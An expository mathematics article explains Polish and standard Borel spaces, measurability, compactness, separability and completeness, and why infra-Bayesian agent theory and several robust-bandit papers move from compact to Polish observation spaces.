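# Polish and Standard Borel Spaces for Agents with Continuous Observations

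## What are Polish spaces and standard Borel spaces?

A Polish space is a topological space that has a countable dense subset and whose topology comes from some complete metric. A standard Borel space consists of the points and measurable sets of a Polish space, without its topology. Polish spaces are named after the Polish topologists and logicians who first studied them extensively, including Sierpiński, Kuratowski and Tarski. Both notions belong to descriptive set theory, which Tserunyan (2022), in *Introduction to Descriptive Set Theory*, describes as the study of classes of sets that avoid the pathologies the axiom of choice creates. Probabilists use these spaces because the basic theorems on conditional distributions and infinite random sequences hold in them. Gigli (2025), in *Pills of measure theory on Polish spaces*, gives short proofs of the main ones. In the theory of learning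 agents, these spaces are used whenever an agent's observations do not come from a finite list.

The agent alternates forever between acting and receiving an observation. Its history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and it must assign probabilities to histories to compare plans. The form of an observation depends on the sensor. It may be a single bit, or a count, such as the number of packets that arrived in the last second. A camera image with d brightness values is a point of [0,1]^d, and a voltage can be any real number. An observation can also be a probability distribution over any of these sets of values, as when the agent receives someone else's forecast of tomorrow's voltage.

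### Why probabilities need measurable sets

If observations are bits, the agent can assign a probability to each of the 2^n possible strings of n observations, and these determine the probability of any event in the first n steps. This doesn't work if observations are voltages. Under a normal distribution, each exact voltage has probability zero, so the agent has to assign probabilities to sets of readings, such as "between 2 and 3 volts".

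We cannot sensibly assign a probability to every set. The axiom of choice implies that some subsets of the real line have no consistent length, so a uniform distribution cannot assign them a probability. We therefore choose in advance which sets receive probabilities. These are the measurable sets, and they must form a σ-algebra, meaning a family that contains the whole space, the complement of each member, and the union of any countable list of members. Countable unions matter for an agent that runs forever because "the voltage exceeds 5 at some time" is the union, over all time steps t, of the events "the voltage exceeds 5 at time t".

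The usual choice of σ-algebra is the Borel σ-algebra, the smallest one that contains all open sets. For voltages, the intervals alone generate it. It contains every set one is likely to write down, even the set of rational readings, which is a countable union of single points.

### Distance, limits and compactness

The agent also needs to know which readings are close to one another, and a σ-algebra doesn't include that information. Instruments round their readings, so an agent that stores 2.72 instead of 2.7183 should end up with a plan that is nearly as good. If an agent revises its beliefs at every step, those beliefs should ideally approach a limit.

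A metric defines nearness by assigning each pair of points a distance that is symmetric, is zero only between a point and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality. For voltages this is the absolute difference, and for images it can be the largest difference in any pixel. A set is open if each of its points has some small ball around it that stays inside the set, and the collection of all open sets is the topology. Convergence depends only on the topology, and many metrics can produce the same topology. For instance, capping the distance between voltages at 1 puts 3 volts and 300 volts exactly 1 apart, but the same sequences converge as before. The definition of a Polish space requires only that some suitable metric exist because, as Tserunyan explains, we want to be free to change the metric to suit the purpose.

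For infinite sequences of observations x = (x₁, x₂, …) and y = (y₁, y₂, …), with each single-step distance capped at 1, a standard metric is

d(x, y) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ dₙ(xₙ, yₙ).

Two sequences are close when they nearly agree for a long initial stretch. Differences after step 30 contribute less than one part in a billion to the distance between them.

We also need a notion of nearness for distributions, and the usual choice is the weak topology. Distributions μₙ converge weakly to μ when ∫f dμₙ converges to ∫f dμ for every bounded continuous function f. Suppose μₙ puts all its mass on the reading 1/n volts and μ puts all its mass on 0. Then ∫f dμₙ = f(1/n), which tends to f(0), so μₙ converges weakly to μ. But the probability of reading exactly 0 volts is zero under every μₙ and one under μ. In the weak topology, small errors in the readings change a distribution only slightly, which is what one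 wants for a sensor, but the probabilities of particular sets can jump in the limit.

A space is compact if every collection of open sets that covers it has a finite subcollection that covers it. A metric space is compact exactly when every sequence in it has a convergent subsequence. Images in [0,1]^d form a compact space. The space of voltages is not compact because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence. The space of counts is also not compact, because each single point is an open set and no finite number of these sets covers the whole space.

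Infinite sequences of bits form a compact space too. Infinite sequences of counts do not, and their space is not even a countable union of compact sets, whereas the voltages are the union of the compact intervals [−n, n]. Tserunyan proves the claim about counts by diagonalisation. In a compact set of count sequences, the entries at any given step are bounded. So for any list K₁, K₂, … of compact sets, there is a sequence whose n-th entry, for every n, is larger than the n-th entry of every sequence in Kₙ. This sequence is in none of the sets, so they do not cover the space.

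### Separability and completeness

A space is separable if it has a countable dense subset, that is, a countable list of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. All the observation spaces above are separable, including the spaces of distributions. Gigli shows that if X is Polish, then so is the space of probability distributions on X under the weak topology. The dense subset in the proof consists of the distributions that put rational weights on finitely many points from a countable dense subset of X.

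| Observation | A countable dense subset | Compact? |
|---|---|---|
| Bit | both values | yes |
| Count | all counts | no |
| Camera image | images with rational brightness values | yes |
| Voltage | rational voltages | no |
| Distribution over images | finitely many rational images with rational weights | yes |
| Distribution over voltages | finitely many rational voltages with rational weights | no |

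Whether a space is separable can depend on its metric. Suppose an instrument delivers an infinite record of bounded readings at once, and let the distance between two records be the supremum of their absolute differences over all steps (the sup norm). Among the records made only of zeros and ones, any two different ones are at distance 1, so the open balls of radius 1/2 around them do not overlap. There are uncountably many such balls, and a dense subset must have a point in each, so no countable subset is dense. With the weighted sum above as the metric, the same records of zeros and ones form a compact Polish space.

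An uncountable discrete set is not separable for a similar reason. If the readings are real numbers and any two different readings are at distance 1, then every single point is open, so a dense subset has to contain all of them. Both examples are complete, so completeness alone does not make a space Polish. Neither example is a standard Borel space. In the discrete example, every subset is open and therefore Borel, so there are strictly more Borel sets than on the ordinary real line, which the theorem stated below rules out for standard Borel spaces. The records of zeros and ones produce the same excess of Borel sets inside the sup-norm space.

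A sequence is Cauchy if, for every positive distance, all its terms from some point on lie within that distance of one another. A metric is complete if every Cauchy sequence has a limit in the space. The usual distance is complete on the voltages. It is not complete on (0,1), the output range of a saturating sensor that never reaches 0 or 1, because the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … is Cauchy but its limit, 0, is outside the range. The space (0,1) is still Polish, because it is separable and a different metric with the same open sets is complete.

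But it is. Write b(x) for the distance from x to the nearer endpoint. Gigli uses the metric

d′(x, y) = |x − y| + |1/b(x) − 1/b(y)|,

which stretches the space near its ends. Between 0.1 and 0.01 the usual distance is 0.09, while the new one is 0.09 + |10 − 100| = 90.09. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … is no longer Cauchy, because its terms now move ever further from where they started. Sequences that converge to a point inside (0,1) still do so, since 1/b varies continuously there. The topology is therefore unchanged and the new metric is complete. What counts as a missing limit depended on the metric, and for the definition it is enough that one complete metric exists.

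A subset of a Polish space is itself Polish exactly when it is the intersection of countably many open sets. The irrational numbers qualify because removing any single rational from the real line leaves an open set, and the irrationals are the intersection of these countably many sets.

### Forgetting the topology

The rational numbers with their usual topology are not a Polish space, though they can arise as observations, for example from a sensor that reports the ratio of two counts. By the Baire category theorem, any countable collection of dense open subsets of a nonempty complete metric space has a dense, and therefore nonempty, intersection. Removing a single number q from the rationals leaves a dense open subset. There are countably many such subsets, one for each rational q, and their intersection is empty. So no complete metric induces the usual topology on the rationals.

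The rationals still cause no problems for probability, because they form a standard Borel space. A space is standard Borel if *some* Polish topology on the set produces its measurable sets, even if that isn't the topology we started with. Each single rational is a closed set, and every set of rationals is a countable union of single points, so every set of rationals is Borel. Every set of counts is Borel too, so any one-to-one matching of the rationals with the counts also matches their measurable sets. Since the counts are Polish, this matching gives the rationals a Polish topology that produces the same measurable sets as before. More generally, Tserunyan explains that a subset of a Polish space, with its inherited measurable sets, is standard Borel exactly when it is a Borel subset.

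Two spaces are Borel isomorphic if some one-to-one correspondence between them carries measurable sets to measurable sets in both directions. Kuratowski's isomorphism theorem states that any two standard Borel spaces with equally many points are Borel isomorphic. *Polish spaces up to Borel isomorphism* (gel, PlanetMath, 2013) states that every Polish space is Borel isomorphic to a finite set, the natural numbers or the real line, and to only one of these. So voltages, camera images, infinite bit sequences, the interval [0,1] and distributions over voltages are all Borel isomorphic to one another. The textbook chapter *Borel Isomorphism* reasonably calls this surprising, since one would expect Borel isomorphism to require more than an equal number of points.

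The proof for uncountable spaces has three steps.

1. Take a countable list of open balls U₁, U₂, … around the points of a dense subset, with rational radii. Send each point x to the bit sequence whose n-th bit is 1 if x lies in Uₙ and 0 otherwise. Different points get different sequences, because some small ball contains one and misses the other. This embeds the space measurably in the bit sequences.
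2. In the other direction, every uncountable Polish space contains a copy of the space of bit sequences. One finds two disjoint small pieces, then two smaller pieces inside each, and continues. Completeness ensures that each nested chain of pieces closes in on an actual point.
3. The Schröder–Bernstein argument of set theory splices two such embeddings into a single one-to-one correspondence. The splice is measurable because of the Luzin–Souslin theorem, by which a one-to-one Borel map sends Borel sets to Borel sets.

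For [0,1], the correspondence is almost the usual one between a number and its binary expansion. Fractions such as 1/2 and 3/8 have two expansions each, but there are only countably many of them, so we can match them separately with the countably many sequences that are eventually all zeros or all ones.

The correspondence between brightness readings and bit sequences does not preserve closeness. The readings 0.4999997 and 0.5000003 differ by less than a millionth, but their binary expansions begin 0.0111… and 0.1000…. Because the two numbers add up to exactly 1, their expansions differ in every bit, so their weighted distance as sequences is 1, the greatest possible. A rule that depends only on the first bit is continuous on bit sequences, but as a rule about brightness it jumps at 1/2.

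A different coding would not avoid the problem. The space of bit sequences splits into two disjoint open pieces, the sequences that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1, but the interval cannot be split this way. A one-to-one correspondence between the bit sequences and the interval therefore cannot be continuous in either direction.

Thus a theorem about agents that is stated only in terms of measurable sets carries over from bit sequences to voltages without a new proof. A theorem that relies on continuity, approximation or compactness does not carry over automatically. For example, the real line and [0,1] are Borel isomorphic, but only [0,1] is compact. The recoding also leaves the observation space infinite, since it turns a single voltage into an infinite string of bits.

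### Kernels, policies and worst cases

A kernel is a measurable map from the points of one space to probability distributions on another. A noisy voltmeter is an example. To each true voltage v it assigns the normal distribution with mean v and standard deviation 0.1. Measurability here means that for every Borel set C the probability K(v)(C) is a measurable function of v, which Gigli shows to be the same as saying that v ↦ K(v) is a Borel map into the space of distributions with its weak topology. The condition is there so that one can average over v. If the first observation has distribution μ and the second depends on it through K, then

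P(o₁ ∈ B and o₂ ∈ C) = ∫_B K(x)(C) dμ(x).

A policy (called a strategy in game theory) assigns to each finite history an action, or a distribution over actions. If actions and observations come from Polish spaces, the finite histories also form a Polish space, because countable products and countable disjoint unions of Polish spaces are Polish. A randomised policy is a kernel from histories to actions, and an environment is a kernel from histories and actions to observations. Applying the two kernels in turn gives a distribution on histories of each finite length, each consistent with the one before. By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, exactly one distribution on infinite histories agrees with all of them.

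Sometimes no single distribution deserves trust. A credal set is a nonempty closed convex set of distributions, "closed" in the sense of the weak topology, and the worst-case expectation of a payoff f over a credal set C is

inf { ∫f dμ : μ in C }.

An imagined adversary, called nature, picks the distribution in C that is worst for the agent. Suppose a lamp will show green or red, and the agent knows only that the probability p of green lies between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 on green has worst-case expectation 0.3, when nature picks p = 0.3. A bet that pays 1 on red has worst-case expectation 0.4, when nature picks p = 0.6. Holding both bets pays 1 for certain, but the separate worst-case expectations add up to only 0.7, so worst-case expectations do not add the way ordinary ones do.

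Randomising can help for the same reason. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose its bet, and p is fixed before the coin lands, the expected payoff is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 whatever p is. This guarantees a higher expected payoff than either bet alone. With a single known p, randomising could not beat the better bet, because its expected payoff would be the average of the two bets' payoffs.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that plan against such worst cases, generalises credal sets to objects it calls infradistributions.

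With two outcomes, there is always a worst distribution, at one end of the interval, but with counts there may not be one. Suppose the credal set contains every distribution over the counts, and the payoff is 1/(n + 1) when the count is n. Certainty of the count 999 gives an expected payoff of 0.001, and certainty of a large enough count brings it as close to zero as we like, but every distribution gives more than zero. The worst-case expectation is therefore 0, and no distribution in the set attains it. If the credal set is compact and the payoff is bounded and continuous, a worst distribution always exists, because the expectation varies continuously with the distribution and a continuous function on a compact space attains its minimum.

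## Why do agent papers start with compact spaces, and why do they leave them?

If an agent has finitely many actions and finitely many possible observations, its infinite histories form a compact space. Every credal set over these histories is then also compact, so a worst distribution exists for every continuous payoff. Many papers start from this case because compactness makes the proofs short. They leave it when the observations are counts or voltages, or when an operation in the theory produces a space that isn't compact.

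### Why finitely many choices give a compact space

Suppose the agent has two actions and three possible observations, so each step of a history is one of six pairs. In any infinite sequence of infinite histories, some pair is the first step of infinitely many histories, and we keep only the histories that start with it. Some pair is the second step of infinitely many of those, so we keep only the histories with that second step, and continue in this way. We then pick one history from the first batch, one from the second batch that comes later in the sequence, and so on. The chosen histories agree on longer and longer initial stretches, so they converge to an infinite history. Every sequence therefore has a convergent subsequence, so the space of infinite histories is compact.

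With counts, the argument already fails at the first stage, because the first observations can be 1, 2, 3, … and never repeat.

When observations are discrete, a convenient distance between two histories is γᵗ, where t is the number of steps before they first differ. The agent's discount factor γ, a number strictly between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. Suppose that each reward lies in [0,1] and depends only on the history so far, and that the reward at step n + 1 has weight (1 − γ)γⁿ. The weights of all steps after the first t add up to γᵗ, so two histories at distance γᵗ differ in total reward by at most γᵗ. Total reward is therefore a continuous function of the history.

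The indicator function of an event equals 1 on the histories where the event happens and 0 on the rest. For a finite history h, the event "the history begins with h" has a continuous indicator, because any two histories that agree for as many steps as h contains get the same value. The indicator is also continuous for every event whose outcome is known after a fixed number of steps, such as "the lamp was green at least twice in the first ten steps". The indicator of "the lamp is green at some time" is not continuous. Histories in which the first green comes at step n converge, as n grows, to a history with no green, so the indicator is 1 at every history in the sequence but 0 at the limit.

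Infra-Bayesianism relies on these continuous indicators because it defines worst-case expectations only for continuous functions. To condition on an event, an infra-Bayesian agent evaluates a function that equals one payoff where the event happens and another elsewhere. This function is continuous if the indicator and the two payoffs are, so an agent with discrete observations can condition on any finite history. The theory's developers decided against allowing all bounded measurable functions because they would have had to admit finitely additive measures, which need not be countably additive. One such measure on the counts gives probability zero to each count and one to the set of all counts.

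### What proofs take from compactness

Compactness guarantees that an optimal policy exists. A deterministic policy picks one of finitely many actions for each finite history, and there are countably many finite histories, so the thinning argument above, applied to one history at a time, shows that the policies form a compact space. If two policies agree on all histories of fewer than t steps, they produce the same distribution over the first t steps in any given environment, and their expected total rewards differ by at most γᵗ. This bound is the same for every environment, so it also holds for the worst-case expected reward over any set of environments. Because there are finitely many histories of fewer than t steps, a convergent sequence of policies eventually agrees with its limit on all of them. The worst-case reward is therefore a continuous function on a compact space, so some policy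 attains its maximum.

The set of all distributions over infinite histories is also compact. The probabilities of the finite histories determine such a distribution. Every sequence of distributions has a subsequence along which the probability of each finite history converges. In the example with six pairs, the probability of a history is the sum of the probabilities of its six one-step continuations, and this remains true in the limit. By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, the limiting probabilities define a distribution, and the subsequence converges weakly to it.

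When observations are counts, the sums have infinitely many terms, so the limits of the probabilities can add up to less than 1. For example, if μₙ assigns probability 1 to the first count being n, then the probability of each particular count tends to 0 as n grows, and these limits add up to 0.

This compactness depends on the weak topology. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If two distributions each assign probability 1 to a different history, their total variation distance is 1, even if the histories agree for a million steps. An infinite sequence of such distributions, each on a different history, therefore has no subsequence that converges in total variation. In the weak topology, two distributions whose histories agree for that long are close. This suits an agent whose hypotheses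 only approximate the true environment, because it can count a hypothesis as nearly right if its predictions stay accurate for a long time, even if they eventually fail.

Third, every continuous function on a compact metric space is uniformly continuous. For any tolerance ε, there is a distance δ such that any two points within δ of each other have values within ε of each other. If each step of a history has only finitely many possible observations, then a fixed number of initial steps, the same for every history, determines a continuous payoff to within ε. A proof can then work with a finite tree of histories.

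With counts, there may be no such number of steps. Suppose the first count is k, and the payoff is 1 if the count k steps later is even and 0 otherwise. This payoff is continuous because its value is known by step k + 1, but k can be arbitrarily large. With voltages, the same problem can arise within a single reading. The payoff sin(v²) is bounded and continuous, but a rounding error of 0.001 volts, which changes it by less than 0.003 near 1 volt, can change it from 1 to almost −1 near 1,571 volts.

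Compactness also helps justify exchanging a maximum and a minimum. In the lamp example, the agent can guarantee an expected payoff of 0.5 by tossing a fair coin, and it cannot guarantee more. If nature must choose p first, it can hold the agent to the same amount by choosing p = 0.5. Sion's minimax theorem gives this equality for suitable payoffs when both sides choose from convex sets and at least one set is compact. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses the theorem to rewrite a measure of how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn, and assumes for this step that the class is compact.

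Without compactness, it can matter a great deal who commits first. Suppose the agent and nature each name a whole number, and the agent receives 1 if its number is larger and 0 otherwise. If the agent commits to a distribution first, nature can reply with a number so large that the agent almost certainly loses, so the agent cannot guarantee an expected payoff above 0. If nature commits first, the agent can get an expected payoff as close to 1 as it likes.

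### Continuous observations can be compact

Continuous observations can still form a compact space, as they do when they lie in [0,1]^d. Any sequence of camera images has a convergent subsequence, so the thinning argument still works if we require steps to converge instead of being identical. If the set of actions is finite or otherwise compact, the space of infinite histories is compact. The space of distributions over histories is then compact too, continuous payoffs attain their minima, and continuous functions are uniformly continuous.

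An agent that observes a brightness in [0,1] loses continuous indicators for all events about a single reading except the certain and impossible ones, because the interval cannot be split into two disjoint, nonempty open sets. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead condition on a continuous weight, such as one that equals 1 at a reading of 0.5 and falls to 0 at 0.49 and 0.51.

There are also uncountably many possible histories after even a single observation, and a distribution can give positive probability to only countably many of them. The agent therefore can't in general find the probability of the next observation by dividing the probability of the longer history by that of the shorter one, because both may be zero. Its policy also has to specify an action for uncountably many histories.

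With counts, by contrast, the indicators are still continuous and the list is still countable, but the space is no longer compact. With finitely many actions, the four basic cases are as follows.

| Observations | Infinite histories compact? | Continuous indicators for finite histories? | Countably many finite histories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | yes | yes | yes |
| Counts | no | yes | yes |
| Brightness in [0,1] | yes | no | no |
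| Voltages | no | no | no |

Function spaces can fail to be compact even when all their values are bounded. Suppose an instrument delivers a whole curve, say the sound level over one second, as a continuous function from [0,1] to [0,1]. Let the distance between two curves be the largest gap between them. These curves form a Polish space, but it is not compact. The curves t, t², t³, … tend to 0 at every time before t = 1 and equal 1 at t = 1, so no subsequence converges to a continuous curve. If the instrument limits how steeply its output can rise or fall, the curves within that limit form a compact space, by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem.

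Adding the missing limits can restore compactness. The counts, for example, become compact if we add a point ∞ as the limit of 1, 2, 3, …. When the payoff is 1/(n + 1) and nature may choose any distribution, nature now has a worst choice, which is to put all probability on ∞. However, no sensor reports ∞. The extension also excludes some continuous payoffs, such as a bet that pays 1 on even counts and 0 on odd ones, because they cannot be extended continuously to ∞.

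### Why infra-Bayesianism moved to Polish spaces

The original formulation of infra-Bayesianism allows any compact metric space. Its developers thought it could probably be generalised, but they expected that to be significantly harder and left it for later. The theory of agents they built on it allows only finitely many actions and observations at each step.

In 2020 they extended the basic theory to Polish spaces, partly because they wanted infradistributions over the natural numbers and the real line, which the original definition excludes. The extension also covers the space of distributions over any Polish space and the space of continuous functions on a compact space.

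Updating was another reason to leave compact spaces. The points to which an observation gives positive weight form an open set, and an open subset of a compact space is usually not compact. The original theory therefore had to add the boundary points, even though the observation gives them weight zero. The extended theory can leave them out because an open subset of a Polish space is Polish.

The developers also said that the general setting helped them better understand which conditions an infradistribution needs. On a Polish space, they had to require compact almost-support so that compactness arguments still work up to a small error. A compact space meets this requirement automatically, because the whole space is a compact set. The added generality made the proofs longer, because their old compactness lemma no longer applied and continuous functions were no longer automatically uniformly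 continuous.

These reasons concern how the theory fits together. They would apply even if every real sensor had a limited range and finitely many possible readings.

Infra-Bayesian logic, a formal language for stating hypotheses, still runs into difficulties with continuous spaces even when they are compact. In one version, a predicate on a compact space stands for a closed convex set of measures with total mass at most 1, and the set also contains every measure smaller than one of its members. Joining two predicates with "and" gives the intersection of their sets, and the intended semantics requires this operation to be continuous.

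Intersection isn't continuous on [0,1]. For each point x, let Tₓ be the set of measures that put mass c on x and nothing elsewhere, for every c between 0 and 1. As x approaches 1/2, Tₓ approaches T at 1/2. But the two sets share only the zero measure until x equals 1/2, when their intersection is the whole set. Researchers tried several other settings for the higher-order version of this logic, which allows predicates about predicates, and found none that worked. They could still use a first-order version on finite sets, which covers all their worked examples.

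### What the bandit papers assume

In a multi-armed bandit problem, the agent chooses an option, called an arm, on each round and sees an outcome. No state carries over between rounds. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) attaches an unknown credal set of outcome distributions to each arm. The outcomes form a compact convex set in a finite-dimensional vector space, and the arms also form a compact set. Since the reward is continuous, each arm has a worst distribution. A best arm exists if the guaranteed reward also varies continuously with the arm.

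One of Kosoy's examples is a city with two intersections. Drivers from a residential neighbourhood go either to the beach or to the cinema, each route has its own traffic light, and a third road crosses both. An arm consists of four light durations. An outcome is the number of trips on each of the three roads, scaled to [0,1], so the outcome space is continuous but compact. The expected number of leisure trips is an unknown constant, but nature decides how the trips divide between the beach and the cinema.

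Kosoy's formula for waiting time lets us calculate the worst case. Suppose the expected leisure trips add up to 0.8 and the expected trips on the third road are 0.6. If every light phase lasts one minute, the expected total waiting time is 0.5 in these scaled units, however the leisure trips are split between the cinema and the beach. If beach drivers face a two-minute red light instead, the total is 0.45 when everyone goes to the cinema and about 0.78 when everyone goes to the beach. Nature's options form a closed, bounded line segment, and the worst one is an endpoint.

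This framework also covers finite outcome sets. A patient who may or may not have each of three symptoms has eight possible outcomes. Kosoy represents these as the corners of a simplex, whose other points are the distributions over the eight outcomes. Similarly, a single reward t in [−1,1] can be recorded as the point (1, t, t², …, tⁿ), so that a hypothesis can constrain the first n moments of the reward. If t could be any real number, no compact set would contain all these points.

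After the general definition, Kosoy narrows the hypotheses for the rest of the paper but still allows infinitely many outcomes. Each credal set constrains only the mean outcome, through linear equations. The reward must be convex in the outcome and can't change too quickly. Finding the worst distribution then reduces to finding the worst mean in a compact, finite-dimensional set.

Appel and Kosoy start from "spaces" of actions and observations without stating a topology for either. They define worst-case expectations as minima, which may not exist if the observations are counts. For example, the payoff 1/(n + 1) for a count n has infimum 0 but no minimum. The definition therefore needs either compactness or an infimum in place of the minimum. Their main upper bound assumes a method for estimating the right hypothesis from data. The general-purpose estimator they construct uses a uniform distribution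 over observations, which does not exist for counts. They say this estimator is computable if the sets of observations and hypotheses are finite, and their extension to infinitely many hypotheses still requires a finite set of observations.

Appel and Kosoy then treat two special cases. The first is robust linear bandits with finitely many actions and observations. The second is a robust Markov decision process, in which nature chooses the distribution of the next state and reward from a set that depends on the current state and action. There are finitely many states and actions, but each observation is a whole episode, including rewards in [0,1]. The observation space is therefore continuous and compact, and they build a separate estimator for it.

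*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) defines credal sets over a general outcome domain and requires them to be closed in the weak topology. It writes the worst case as a minimum without stating compactness. Its efficient algorithm assumes that arms and outcomes come from Euclidean balls, that rewards are linear, and that hypotheses constrain only the mean outcome. Having infinitely many possible outcomes does not prevent the algorithm from computing the worst case, because the allowed means lie in a ball of known, finite dimension.

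| Theory or paper | Space in the general definition | Spaces in the more specific results |
|---|---|---|
| Original infra-Bayesianism | any compact metric space | finitely many actions and observations per step in the theory of agents |
| Extended infra-Bayesianism | any Polish space, with compact almost-support | finitely many outcomes for entropy |
| Infra-Bayesian logic | compact Polish spaces | finite sets for the first-order version |
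| Kosoy | compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space | the same, with linear constraints on the mean outcome |
| Appel and Kosoy | "spaces" with no stated topology | finite observations for the general-purpose estimator and linear bandits; rewards in [0,1] for robust decision processes |
| Kosoy and Pathak | general outcome domain with a weak topology on its distributions | Euclidean balls |

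The three bandit papers construct complete learning algorithms only for finite or compact outcome spaces. Kosoy's algorithm, Kosoy and Pathak's, and Appel and Kosoy's for robust decision processes all handle continuous outcomes, but none covers counts or voltages without an upper limit.

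## What do separability and completeness each provide?

Many arguments for compact spaces still work in modified form on Polish spaces that are not compact, with separability and completeness supplying different steps. Separability often makes it enough to check countably many sets or functions instead of uncountably many. Completeness ensures that a sequence of ever finer approximations converges to a point in the space.

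### Events about two observations

Suppose an agent wants the probability that two successive observations are equal, perhaps to detect a stuck sensor. A joint distribution assigns a probability to each rectangle A × B, the event that the first observation lies in A and the second in B, and to every other set in the product σ-algebra, which the rectangles generate. The pairs also form a metric space, whose open sets generate a Borel σ-algebra. This σ-algebra contains the diagonal, the set of pairs (x, x), because the diagonal is closed. Billingsley (1999), in *Convergence of Probability Measures*, shows that every set in the product σ-algebra is Borel. If the space is separable, every open set of pairs is a countable union of open rectangles, so the two σ-algebras coincide and the joint distribution assigns the diagonal a probability.

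For equality, we can write the union down. Let U₁, U₂, … be the balls with rational radii around the points of a countable dense subset. Two observations x and y differ exactly when some Uₙ contains x but not y, so

{x ≠ y} = ⋃ₙ Uₙ × (X ∖ Uₙ).

For voltages, this means two readings differ exactly when some interval with rational endpoints contains the first but not the second. Separability also ensures that the distance between two random observations is itself a random variable. *Convergence of probability measures and limit theorems* (Pain, 2026) assumes separability for this reason when defining convergence in probability, which uses the probability that a distance exceeds ε.

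Now let X be a discrete space with more points than the real line, such as the set of all functions from [0,1] to {0,1}, with any two distinct functions at distance 1. The diagonal is still closed, but it is not in the product σ-algebra. *Journal of Obscure Results 1* (MacIver, 2006) gives a short proof of this result, known as Nedoma's pathology.

1. Every set in the product σ-algebra already belongs to the σ-algebra that some countable list of rectangles generates. These rectangles have countably many sides A₁, A₂, ….
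2. Put two points of X in the same class if they belong to exactly the same sides. Each class corresponds to an infinite sequence of yes-or-no answers, so there are at most as many classes as real numbers. The set from step 1 is a union of products of two classes.
3. If the diagonal were such a union, it would consist of at most as many products as there are real numbers. It has more points than that, so some product would contain two different points (u, u) and (v, v). That product would then also contain (u, v), which is not on the diagonal.

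In this space, a joint distribution on the product σ-algebra may not assign a probability to the event that two observations are equal. Lack of separability alone doesn't cause this, because the real numbers with the discrete metric are not separable, yet the formula above still works with ordinary intervals.

### Approximating and learning a distribution

An agent can store a distribution on finitely many points as a list of points and weights. On a separable space, such distributions can approximate any distribution arbitrarily closely. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance is a standard measure of closeness. For distributions μ and ν, it is the infimum of all ε > 0 such that μ(B) ≤ ν(Bᵋ) + ε for every Borel set B, where Bᵋ contains all points at distance less than ε from B. Pain shows that on a separable space, convergence in this distance is the same as weak convergence.

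Suppose a voltage has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 volt. We round each value to the nearest tenth of a volt and move values outside the range from −3 to 3 volts to the nearer endpoint. This leaves 61 possible values. All but about 0.23 per cent of the probability moves by at most 0.05 volts, so the new distribution is within 0.05 of the original. In the general proof, we take small balls around the points of a dense subset, keep enough of them to capture nearly all the probability, and move the probability in each ball to its centre.

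Even without separability, for any distribution and any k bounded payoffs, some distribution on at most k + 1 points gives each payoff the same expected value. Separability adds that a single countable list of distributions approximates all the others. No such list exists on an uncountable discrete space. For each point x, the distributions that give x more than half their mass form an open set in the weak topology, because the indicator of a single point is continuous. These uncountably many open sets do not overlap, so no countable list is dense.

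Separability also lets an agent learn an unknown distribution from independent samples. After n observations, the empirical distribution puts weight 1/n on each of them. Bell (2015), in *The Glivenko-Cantelli theorem*, proves that on any separable metrizable space, the empirical distributions converge weakly to the true distribution with probability 1. Mathematicians often name this general version of the theorem after V. S. Varadarajan.

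For one bounded continuous payoff g, the strong law of large numbers implies that the average of g over the observations converges to its true expectation, except on an event of probability zero. Weak convergence requires this for uncountably many payoffs, and uncountably many exceptional events could together have positive probability. To avoid this problem, Bell replaces the metric with one that gives the same topology and for which finitely many balls of any given radius cover the space. For voltages, |arctan x − arctan y| is such a metric. The bounded functions that are uniformly continuous in this metric have a countable dense subset. It is enough to test weak convergence on that subset, and the countably many exceptional events together have probability zero.

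The proof does not use completeness, but it gives no rate of convergence that holds for all distributions. For example, if a count is uniformly distributed over a million values, a thousand observations cover at most 0.1 per cent of those values, so the Lévy–Prokhorov distance between the empirical distribution and the true one is at least 0.999.

To see why separability matters here, suppose that any two different voltages are at distance 1. Every function is then continuous, including the indicator of the set of voltages seen so far. The empirical distribution always gives this set probability 1, while a normal distribution gives it probability 0. This isn't quite a counterexample, because every subset of this space is Borel, and the normal distribution does not assign a probability to every subset of the line.

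A true counterexample would need a distribution that assigns a probability to every subset of some space and probability zero to each point. The existence of such a distribution does not follow from the usual axioms of set theory. Billingsley notes that the continuum hypothesis rules one out on a set with as many points as the real line. If no such distribution exists, every Borel distribution on a metric space gives probability one to some separable part of the space, and the convergence theorem applies on that part.

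### Ulam's theorem

A distribution is tight if, for every ε > 0, some compact set has probability at least 1 − ε. Every distribution on the real line is tight because a long enough interval [−n, n] captures almost all the probability. The space of infinite sequences of counts is a harder case because no countable collection of compact sets covers it. Every probability distribution on a Polish space is nevertheless tight (Ulam's theorem). Billingsley and Pain give essentially the same proof.

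1. **Cover.** Choose a complete metric and a dense sequence x₁, x₂, …. For each k, the balls of radius 1/k around these points cover the space.
2. **Keep finitely many.** As N grows, the probability of the union of the first N balls of radius 1/k rises to 1. Choose Nₖ large enough that the first Nₖ of them have probability at least 1 − ε/2ᵏ.
3. **Intersect.** Keep only the points that lie in one of the chosen balls for every k. The set we discard for radius 1/k has probability at most ε/2ᵏ, so we discard at most ε in total.
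4. **Take the closure.** For each radius, finitely many balls cover the remaining set, so the set is totally bounded. Its closure is totally bounded too. As a closed subset of a complete space, the closure is also complete, and these two properties make it compact.

Step 1 uses separability, and step 4, the last, is the only one that uses completeness. Step 4 uses the thinning argument for finitely many observations, with finitely many balls of each radius in place of finitely many possible steps. This produces a Cauchy subsequence, which has a limit because the space is complete.

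Suppose an agent makes each observation by tossing a fair coin until it lands heads and counting the tosses. A count exceeds b with probability 2⁻ᵇ. The sequences whose n-th count is at most n + 10 for every n form a compact set, because each step has finitely many possible values. The probability that a sequence falls outside this set is at most the sum of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁰⁾ over all n, which is 1/1024. Replacing 10 with ever larger numbers gives compact sets whose union has probability one. The union still omits many sequences, such as 1, 4, 9, 16, ….

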